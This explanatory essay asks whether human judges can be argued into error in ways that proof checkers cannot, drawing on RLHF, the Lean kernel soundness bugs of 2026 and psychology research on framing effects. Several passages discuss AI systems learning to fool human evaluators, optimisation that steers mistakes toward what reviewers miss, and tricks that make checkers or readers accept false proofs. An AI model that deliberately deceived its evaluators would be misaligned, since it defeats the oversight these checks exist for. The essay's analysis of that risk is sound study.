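# Can human judges of goodness be argued into error in a way that proof checkers cannot?

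## What it means to check an answer and to persuade a judge

A proof checker is a computer program that reads a mathematical proof in a formal language and tests each step against fixed rules. No such program exists for most things people care about. People decide whether a policy is wise or a piece of advice is kind by reading and listening. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on both programs and people to decide which of a system's answers to accept and which to reward in training. Human judges respond to how a case is presented as well as to its content, a weakness that the programs lack.

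Suppose an author submits a false proof to a proof checker and attaches a moving speech. In it, the author claims to have spent eleven years on the work at the request of a dying teacher, and says that everyone who understands the subject already agrees with it. The program either skips the speech as a comment or stops with a syntax error, and the false step doesn't pass in either case. Now suppose the author reads the same speech to a panel of nine residents to support a bad policy, such as closing a town's only clinic. A few of them may well vote for a plan that they would have rejected if they had only read it.

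The checker and the panel are both *verifiers*, which here means any program, person or AI model that takes a proposed answer and accepts or rejects it. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer, and *complete* if it accepts every right answer that comes with adequate support. Neither property is much use alone. For example, a panel that rejects every plan is perfectly sound. *Persuadability* is how much a judge's verdict changes with features of the presentation that are unrelated to whether the answer is right, such as its length or a tremor in the speaker's voice.

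Let V(x, s) be the verdict on answer x in presentation s. A judge is sound if V(x, s) is "reject" for every wrong x and every possible s. A judge is persuadable on x if two presentations, s and s′, contain the same evidence but V(x, s) differs from V(x, s′). One of those verdicts must be wrong, so a persuadable judge errs on at least one presentation. But a judge can be unsound without being persuadable. For example, a checker with a bug might accept some false theorem however it is presented.

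Computer scientists can sometimes quantify soundness. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, which picks questions at random so that the prover cannot prepare for them. A false claim can still pass by chance. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which sets tasks of this kind for AI agents, defines a soundness error as the acceptance of a false claim, even from a prover that chooses its strategy adversarially. For six families of tasks, the paper gives a probability of soundness error below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million, even if a dishonest prover knows exactly how the verifier works.

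Nobody has a bound like that for a person. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), Zhang and Sedoc (2025) had to assume, to extend the guarantees to a human verifier questioning a language model, that the person can confirm valid responses and identify errors before reaching a finite limit of fatigue. This is a strong assumption, since a prover can tire the person by making its answer longer. An AI verifier may also reject good answers or miss flawed arguments near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, *Trust but Verify* found that the answers its AI verifier accepted were hardly more often right than the ones it rejected.

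### Average error and worst-case error

A judge's *average error* is how often it is wrong on ordinary answers, and its *worst-case error* is how often it is wrong on answers chosen to fool it. Average error can be zero even when worst-case error is 100%. Suppose an examiner marks essays correctly, except that any essay containing a certain obscure Latin phrase gets full marks. Ordinary students never use the phrase, so the examiner's average error is zero, and an audit of a thousand past essays would find no mistakes. But a student who learns about the phrase can get full marks for a bad essay every time.

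Some published guarantees bound false acceptance for every strategy a prover might adopt, while others bound only an average over a distribution of tasks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sorts earlier work by this difference. Amit and colleagues (2025) deliberately combine the two approaches in their Self-Proving Models, where soundness has to hold against every prover but the model's success at convincing the verifier is averaged over inputs. Applying the stricter requirement to soundness seems right, because being convinced of something false by a dishonest prover is worse for users than missing an answer when an honest prover fails to convince the verifier.

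For most everyday judging, average error is a sensible measure, because most people who submit work are not looking for ways to exploit the judge's mistakes. An optimiser, meaning any process, human or mechanical, that tries many candidates and keeps whichever score best, can exploit them without intending to deceive. If the score is a judge's approval, the surviving candidates include those the judge approved by mistake, so an error rate from ordinary answers is a poor guide to them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this point to AI systems that do research. It argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even when the systems have no hidden plan to sabotage anything. The paper bases this argument on how training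 works and does not measure how large the effect is.

### Where a verdict becomes a training signal

Judges matter because their verdicts shape the systems they judge. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that received high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people, who typically see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate *reward model* learns from these choices to predict what people would prefer, and can then score answers that no person reads.

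This training can require little human judgement. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, reported in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that InstructGPT, an early model OpenAI trained this way to follow instructions, used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way but replaces the people with an AI judge, usually one with written instructions about what a good answer looks like.

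Both methods reward the model according to the judge's verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. If judges favour confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. In an essay defending RLHF, Leike accepted that "at some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators". The same essay also describes a system that searches for mathematical proofs and uses a proof checker to evaluate them. Eloquence does not help such a system, and if the checker works correctly, every proof it accepts is correct relative to the axioms.

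### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it relies on the hope that *evaluation is easier than generation*, so that people can oversee systems that do things people could not do themselves. Leike made an influential version of this argument in *alignment mvp* (2022), where "mvp" stands for "minimal viable product". He argued that humans need only build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, and then recognise its good ideas, rather than solve alignment once and for all. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an idea was promising than to come up with a good one, and asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000.

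Leike states that the plan works only if people can recognise a good proposal, possibly with help from AI they trust. If they can, existing methods such as RLHF might be enough. Otherwise, human researchers are stuck too, because nobody will be able to tell which of their proposals are good. So someone who doubts that people can evaluate proposals seems to have no better plan to offer.

Leike's later essay collects evidence that the principle holds widely. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but hard to find. Football crowds can see who is winning without being able to play. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, but they can't judge nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and many poor supplements are sold. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours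 to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because NeurIPS rejects roughly three papers in four, and two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would already agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, for instance when a polished introduction wins them both over. Nearly all the examples concern average error, and Leike cautions that adversarially constructed inputs may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the randomness during training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will pass the code. The principle also fails for some tasks, such as signatures, where signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine.

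Asking for the best of a million ideas makes the caveat hard to set aside, because picking the best-looking one optimises for the judge's approval. Commenters raised this problem at once when the first essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One wrote that selecting strategies that look promising to a reviewer automatically rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. Another reversed Leike's dilemma, arguing that convincing people will be too easy, because humans readily accept informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws. Putting the argument in formal terms would not help much, in this commenter's view, since someone would still have to argue informally that the formal concepts match the ones people care about. The same commenter wondered how anyone would know when to stop looking for flaws and go ahead.

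The main respondent in that thread grants that people make such mistakes but denies that they settle the matter. Cryptographers have often trusted broken ciphers, yet recognising a good cipher is still easier than inventing one. How much easier depends on the field, with mathematics at one end, fields that rest on complicated judgement at the other, and alignment probably somewhere between. It also depends on the effort that goes into judging. In a short evaluation, fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing good work, but the respondent expects that to reverse quickly once the evaluation is long and well-informed critics are pointing out holes. The objector answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning which attacks a cipher must withstand, and even then nobody knew how to prove it secure.

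A shorter comment in the discussion weakens Leike's dilemma more than either side of that exchange does. The commenter points out that human researchers' proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to come from a search for proposals that look secure but aren't. Reviewers of human work have always relied on the author's good faith, so they could be good enough at judging their colleagues' proposals but not a model's.

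Leike seems to have conceded part of this in a comment whose writer links to Leike's blog as their own writing. The commenter distinguishes a strong claim, that humans can tell all good proposals from bad ones or at least never accept a bad one, from a weaker claim, that humans with AI assistance evaluate better than they generate. The commenter considers the strong claim unlikely to be true, and explains that accepting bad proposals is worse than missing good ones because a judge who misses good ones can make up for it by looking at more. In the terms above, more computing power can make up for lost completeness but not for lost soundness.

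The question has since become practical. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents working as alignment researchers had found training methods that improved safety benchmarks and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. This is impressive work in the part of the field where benchmarks measure progress. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy", and they worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as judging a system's safety from many correlated experiments. Leike, then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that people could still read and understand what models produced, but that research on overseeing hard fuzzy tasks had made little progress despite much of a year's effort. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* also puts evaluation problems first among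 the ways such automation could fail, even with AI systems that are not working against anyone.

Changing one's mind on hearing a good argument is no fault. If the speech to the panel is right that everyone who understands the subject agrees, that is a fair reason to think better of the plan, and residents who ignored it would judge worse. But good and bad persuasion can feel the same to the listener. The essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which the blog Slate Star Codex reposted in 2019, describes agreeing with a reasonable-sounding proposal and realizing only hours later that it was terrible. Its author also expects to be able to out-argue most uneducated people on most topics, until they can say only that everything fits together and they just know it's wrong. Someone who still holds out at that point will reject a fair number of truths along with the clever falsehoods.

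## How a proof checker works and how it can still be wrong

About a hundred years ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof so exactly that nobody has to understand one to check it. In the version Nesterov gives in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". The last statement is the theorem.

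Almost nobody writes proofs this way, because even a short argument takes many steps. Mathematicians who want this certainty use a *proof assistant*, a program that helps them write formal proofs and then checks the result. Formalising a proof used to be slow. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 working years to formalise, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). AI systems can now translate written proofs into formal ones, which mathematicians call *autoformalisation*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its system had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. The system used Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

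### Checking a tiny proof by hand

Every expression in Lean has a type; the number 3, for example, has the type ℕ, the natural numbers. Propositions are types too, and any expression whose type is a proposition counts as a proof of that proposition. Checking a proof therefore means working out the expression's type and comparing it with the theorem. A small program inside Lean, the *proof kernel*, does this. It takes a *formal statement*, which is the theorem written in Lean's language, and a *proof term*, the expression that is supposed to prove it.

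One of the examples in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* is a theorem called `and_swap`. It states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true, or `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` in Lean's notation. The function `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩` proves it. This function takes a proof h of "p and q", splits it into halves and puts them back together in the opposite order. The kernel checks it like this:

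1. A function that turns proofs of A into proofs of B is a proof of "A implies B". So the kernel supposes that h is a proof of `p ∧ q` and works out the type of what the function returns.
2. The right half of a proof of "A and B" is a proof of B, so `h.right` is a proof of q.
3. The left half is a proof of A, so `h.left` is a proof of p.
4. A proof of A paired with a proof of B is a proof of "A and B", so `⟨h.right, h.left⟩` is a proof of `q ∧ p`.
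5. The whole function therefore has the type `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`. This matches the formal statement, and the kernel accepts the proof.

Suppose the author forgets to swap the halves and writes `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`. Every step still follows the rules, but the proof's type is `p ∧ q → p ∧ q`. That is a true theorem, but not the one the author claimed to prove, so the kernel rejects the proof.

The two types must be *definitionally equal*, which means that fixed rules of computation reduce them to the same thing, as 2 + 2 reduces to 4, even if they are written differently. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, lists further checks, such as rejecting a theorem whose name is already in use. Users can also define new kinds of object, called *inductive types*, and the kernel has rules about which definitions are allowed. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem goes through the same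 process, with vastly more steps.

None of these steps depends on how persuasively the author writes. Lean discards comments when it reads a file, including any emotional appeals in them, and translates the rest into a minimal language of names, types and expressions. The kernel uses names only to look things up, so an author who renames `and_swap` to `einstein_proved_this` gets the same result. In symbols, V(x, s) is the same for every presentation s, as long as the formal statement and the proof term don't change.

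The drawback is that the kernel also rejects correct proofs. It would reject nearly every proof in mathematics journals because they are written in English rather than in a formal language it can check.

### Why the kernel is small

People rarely write proof terms themselves. They use *tactics*, which are programs that search for a term, and increasingly they use language models. Lecture notes from MIT call this "untrusted search". If a bug in a tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it, so the error wastes some of the author's time but doesn't make a false theorem pass. The same is true if the bad term comes from a dishonest model. Only the kernel has to be trusted, so its designers try to keep it small enough for other people to read and rewrite.

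Several people have rewritten Lean's kernel. Chris Bailey wrote an independent checker called nanoda in the programming language Rust. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents another, written in Lean itself. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, the shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that most Lean proofs draw on. Lean can export a proof to a file that any of these programs can read, so a careful reader can run several checkers on the same proof. A false proof would pass them all only if the checkers share a flaw or if the proof exploits a different flaw in each.

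Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with the tool comparator. A person writes the formal statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where harmful code can do no damage. It then exports the proof, checks it outside the sandbox with one or more kernels, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

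Even a kernel with no bugs could accept a proof of a false statement if the logic it implements contained a contradiction. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinities. A contradiction in the logic would therefore be a problem for much more than Lean. None of the 2026 failures came from the logic.

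### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

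Kumar's proof was wrong, and it exploited two unrelated bugs, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's bug concerned inductive types nested inside other types. If such a definition had a parameter that it never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it. Someone could hide a malformed expression there and use it to prove `False`, a proposition that has no legitimate proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the trick that "refuted" the Collatz conjecture could also have "proved" it. Nanoda did check the hidden expression, but it had a bug in how it checked expressions that extract part of an object. Kumar's proof hid an expression of that kind in the unused parameter, so both checkers accepted it.

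On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Bailey's checker, nanoda, already had its own fix, after a report from Jeremy Chen the week before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

Nobody writing ordinary Lean could have hit this bug by accident, because the part of Lean that translates the author's text would have caught the malformed expression. The proof bypassed that part with *metaprogramming*, code that sends a definition directly to the kernel. So the bug barely affected Lean's average error but made its worst-case error as bad as it could be, as with the examiner who gives full marks for one obscure Latin phrase. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura replied that this would not help, because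 an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly. He said the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

AI systems found more bugs that summer. A few days before the Collatz affair, Patrick Hulin had found a different soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. The notes for the August 10 release, also from Lean (2026), list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fix definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the bugs could have misled people who used comparator without an external checker. In another, a name containing `_nested`, which should have been only a label, could clash with names that the kernel generated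 for its own use. De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24, with "kernel soundness bug hunt" in its title. An article about Hales's essay, Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), called the period a "summer of soundness bugs".

Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes such trouble more likely. Isabelle constructs inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake there cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's developers avoided the tedious work of deriving this machinery by putting too much of it in the kernel. The Collatz bug supports Paulson's criticism of the design, because it was in the kernel's handling of inductive types. Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught a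 soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes Selsam found. This only partly answers Paulson's doubt, because Selsam's search had found the mistakes first, but a reader who ran both Lean and nanoda would have been safe from them.

Since October, Lean has come with verified kernels. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one called con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of `False`, provided that set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, like the one that caused the Collatz bug, but it doesn't cover the compiler that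 turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust version uses a different compiler, and the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But sceptics can run that proof, like any other Lean proof, through as many other checkers as they like. Lean now has a single command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Size is the more pressing problem. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but one recent project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the current way of using external kernels does not scale that far.

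### Extra axioms and skipped checks

A kernel that works perfectly can also accept a false claim. The easiest way to make this happen is to declare the claim as an axiom, which Lean allows, and then prove it in one line from that axiom. The theorem then holds only if the axiom does. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a proof that the author has not written yet. The editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is only a `sorry`.

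The remedy is a command, `#print axioms`, that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Three are standard, and a reader who finds any other should ask why it is there. A common extra axiom is the assumption that ordinary compiled code, which is much faster than the kernel, has done a long calculation correctly. The security company Trail of Bits exploited such an axiom in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The company had found a flaw in Lean's routine for splitting strings while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code. The resulting "proof" was tiny and received its blue check marks. The kernel had no bug, and anyone who printed the axioms would have seen the extra assumption.

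Lean's debugging options can even skip the kernel. *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, by a pseudonymous author called Sonny, uses seven small files to show what catches each trick. Lean reports a successful build for all seven. One is a real proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number. Printing the axioms and applying strict rules about which ones to allow exposes two of the six fakes, and rerunning the proofs through a kernel exposes a third. The other three pass every automatic check, including nanoda, because their proofs are correct. Sonny changed the definitions in these files so that a line that looks like "2 + 2 = 5" means something else. Only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice.

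### Statements that do not say what their authors meant

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard runs the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. His Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) proposes four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially AI-generated code. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it use only the axioms it is supposed to? Does a second kernel also accept the proof?

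A computer can answer the last three, given enough memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He declined to make any claims about the proof until it had compiled. A checker that runs out of memory gives no verdict, unlike an overloaded referee, who may well approve the proof anyway.

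A person has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. In the Xena post, Buzzard illustrates this with two lines of Lean that define a statement called `FermatsLastTheorem`. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, which looks right at first glance. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The definition should have required a, b and c to be positive. Lean compiles it without an error because a definition can be valid even when the statement it defines is false.

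This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the result and the author would soon wonder why. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is much worse. Suppose the author had typed "n ≥ 3 and n < 3" as the condition. No number satisfies it, so the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

Two lines are easy to read, but many statements rest on definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone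 who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because a wrong definition of a listed group would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. But a misstatement that made the theorem weaker could still be proved, so the proof would not reveal it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for around 38 of 290 results with code, the code does not state, let alone prove, the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the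 formalisations were finished. But a reader who sees a paper next to a folder of verified code will easily assume that the code verifies the paper.

*The Footprint Moved* (2026) applies Buzzard's questions to the pages of the website Artificial Wasteland, which rely on 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The sample is small and comes from people looking for their own mistakes, but all thirteen errors were in the prose, which kernels do not check.

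The most prominent dispute of this kind concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up", meaning that the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point, and published a long written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026). They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and take no position on whether the written proof is correct. They object that the Lean proof is a different proof, so it does not verify the written one.

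In one of their examples, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs m + 5. The written estimate is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked. In a second example, about the fluid's pressure, both the bound and its derivation differ. The Lean proof evidently reaches the theorem without the stronger claims, so the theorem holds even if they are false. A mathematician who wanted to reuse one of the written estimates would have to check it separately.

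Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to how autoformalisation works. The AI system drafts a Lean proof with the written one as a guide, and revises it until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards faithfulness to the written proof. To demonstrate, they gave a GPT-6 model a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, which wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof correctly established the theorem, but a reader who wanted to check the original argument might wrongly have concluded that it was sound.

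### Repairing a kernel and judging a statement

Gopinathan's short proof of `False` showed that Lean's kernel had a bug, and nobody had to be persuaded, because anyone could run the proof. The fix protects everyone who installs it from the same trick, and they can recheck every older proof with the new version. Finding bugs in this way makes the kernel more reliable, even when the people looking for them have bad intentions.

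Misreading a statement is harder to repair. If a referee overlooks a missing condition, correcting that referee won't help the next one, who will be reading a different theorem with a different gap. *Type Checking in Lean 4* also describes how someone could mislead a reader without breaking any of the kernel's rules, for example by changing a definition so deep in the code that no referee will look at it, or by using characters that look identical to familiar ones. The formal statement and the proof would both be legitimate, but the reader would be wrong about what they mean.

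Formal proof still leaves people much less to check. With comparator, a person writes or reads one statement and its definitions, and can ignore the 13 million lines that prove it. This may take a few minutes for theorems that Mathlib's carefully checked definitions can express. People must still judge whether the statements are the right ones and whether the result is interesting, which the kernel "never decides", according to the slides for a lecture at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, would leave people more to do. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman describes Lean as a mechanised sceptic that refuses every claim until the rules compel acceptance. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards believing them without having studied them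 as basically an appeal to authority.

Careful reading may not be enough if people disagree about what the question was. The official statement of the million-dollar Navier–Stokes prize problem, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman in 2000, lets a solver add an external force to the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a force designed to make the solution blow up. Most experts had been thinking of the problem without a force, as Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, and three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can never work without one. Diego Córdoba, who had spent years on blow-up with an external force, points out that every fluid we know of is subject to one, and thinks that including it "makes complete sense". Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the prize problem settled but the most important problem unsolved.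 A rubric, a fixed list of criteria for scoring an answer, can fail to capture what its author wanted in the same way.

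## How wording, order and emotion change moral judgements

Renaming a theorem doesn't change whether Lean's kernel accepts its proof. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people's moral judgements also stay the same when irrelevant details change. A *framing effect* occurs when describing the same facts in different words changes someone's judgement. The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981).

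Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. Both groups had the same two options, because if 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die.

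Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with *prospect theory*, their account of how people choose under uncertainty. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose that saving n lives feels √n good and losing n lives feels √n bad. Saving 200 people for certain then scores √200, or about 14, while the gamble scores a third of √600, or about 8, so people choose the certain option. When the options are described as deaths, the certain option scores −√400, or −20, while the gamble scores two-thirds of −√600, or about −16, so they choose the gamble. The square root is only an illustration, but any curve that flattens in this way produces the same reversal.

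Other researchers have replicated this result many times. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared a positive description of a moral scenario with a negative one. When each description went to a different group, the groups differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical member of one group at about the 69th percentile of the other. But many of the published results only just reached statistical significance, which suggests that studies with weaker results stayed unpublished. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the effect to 0.22 standard deviations, or about the 59th percentile, though this correction is rough because nobody knows what those studies found. The effect is probably real but smaller than the classic experiment suggests.

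### Reordered dilemmas and expert philosophers

In the *trolley problem*, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that people were more willing to pull the lever when the choice was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one. They also varied the order of several dilemmas. Order affected people's judgements in a series built on a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that such effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

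Philosophers often use their intuitions about cases like this as evidence for moral theories. Some responded to the early experiments by arguing that nearly all the participants were laypeople, and that trained philosophers might do better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the blog Daily Nous, calls this the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found order effects of about the same size in philosophers as in two comparison groups.

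For their follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), everyone rated the lever case and a case in which the bystander saves the five by putting a person in the way, either by pushing a hiker or by opening a trapdoor under someone. People who saw the lever case first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of the neutral midpoint. Those who saw it second rated it 4.2, on the bad side, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Pushing the hiker scored 5.5 or 5.2 depending on the order, a difference of only 0.18 standard deviations. People apparently had a firmer view of pushing and adjusted their view of the lever to match it.

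Philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's. They also did no better on versions of the disease problem. When the options were described in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The sample was large enough that the researchers would very probably have noticed even a fairly small advantage for philosophers.

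Encouraging participants to reflect didn't help. Half of them had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the rest, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had stable opinions about them, were no more resistant. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as equally bad when the lever came first and 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' answers shifted more, but the comparison includes only 99 of them and the difference could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found these results surprising, and say they are still inclined to think that people with enough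 expertise wouldn't be much swayed.

One of their earlier findings did not replicate in 2015. In 2012 the order of the cases seemed to change how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Acceptance was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. In 2015 it was 59% and 62%. General principles may be more stable than verdicts on cases. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* describes a similar result, in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a scenario were morally relevant. But in the 2015 study, philosophers' answers about a principle on harming people face to face did depend on whether they had read about the hiker or the trapdoor.

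### Defending answers that people did not give

People can judge the same case differently depending on how it is described. The Swedish psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether people notice when someone else reverses their earlier answer. The researchers call the failure to notice *choice blindness*.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new set underneath, in which "forbidden" had become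 "permitted", while the ratings stayed on the page. The experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what the participant had said.

Participants corrected fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had, at least once, argued for the opposite of their original view. People with extreme views noticed reversals more often, but even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, almost a third went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice.

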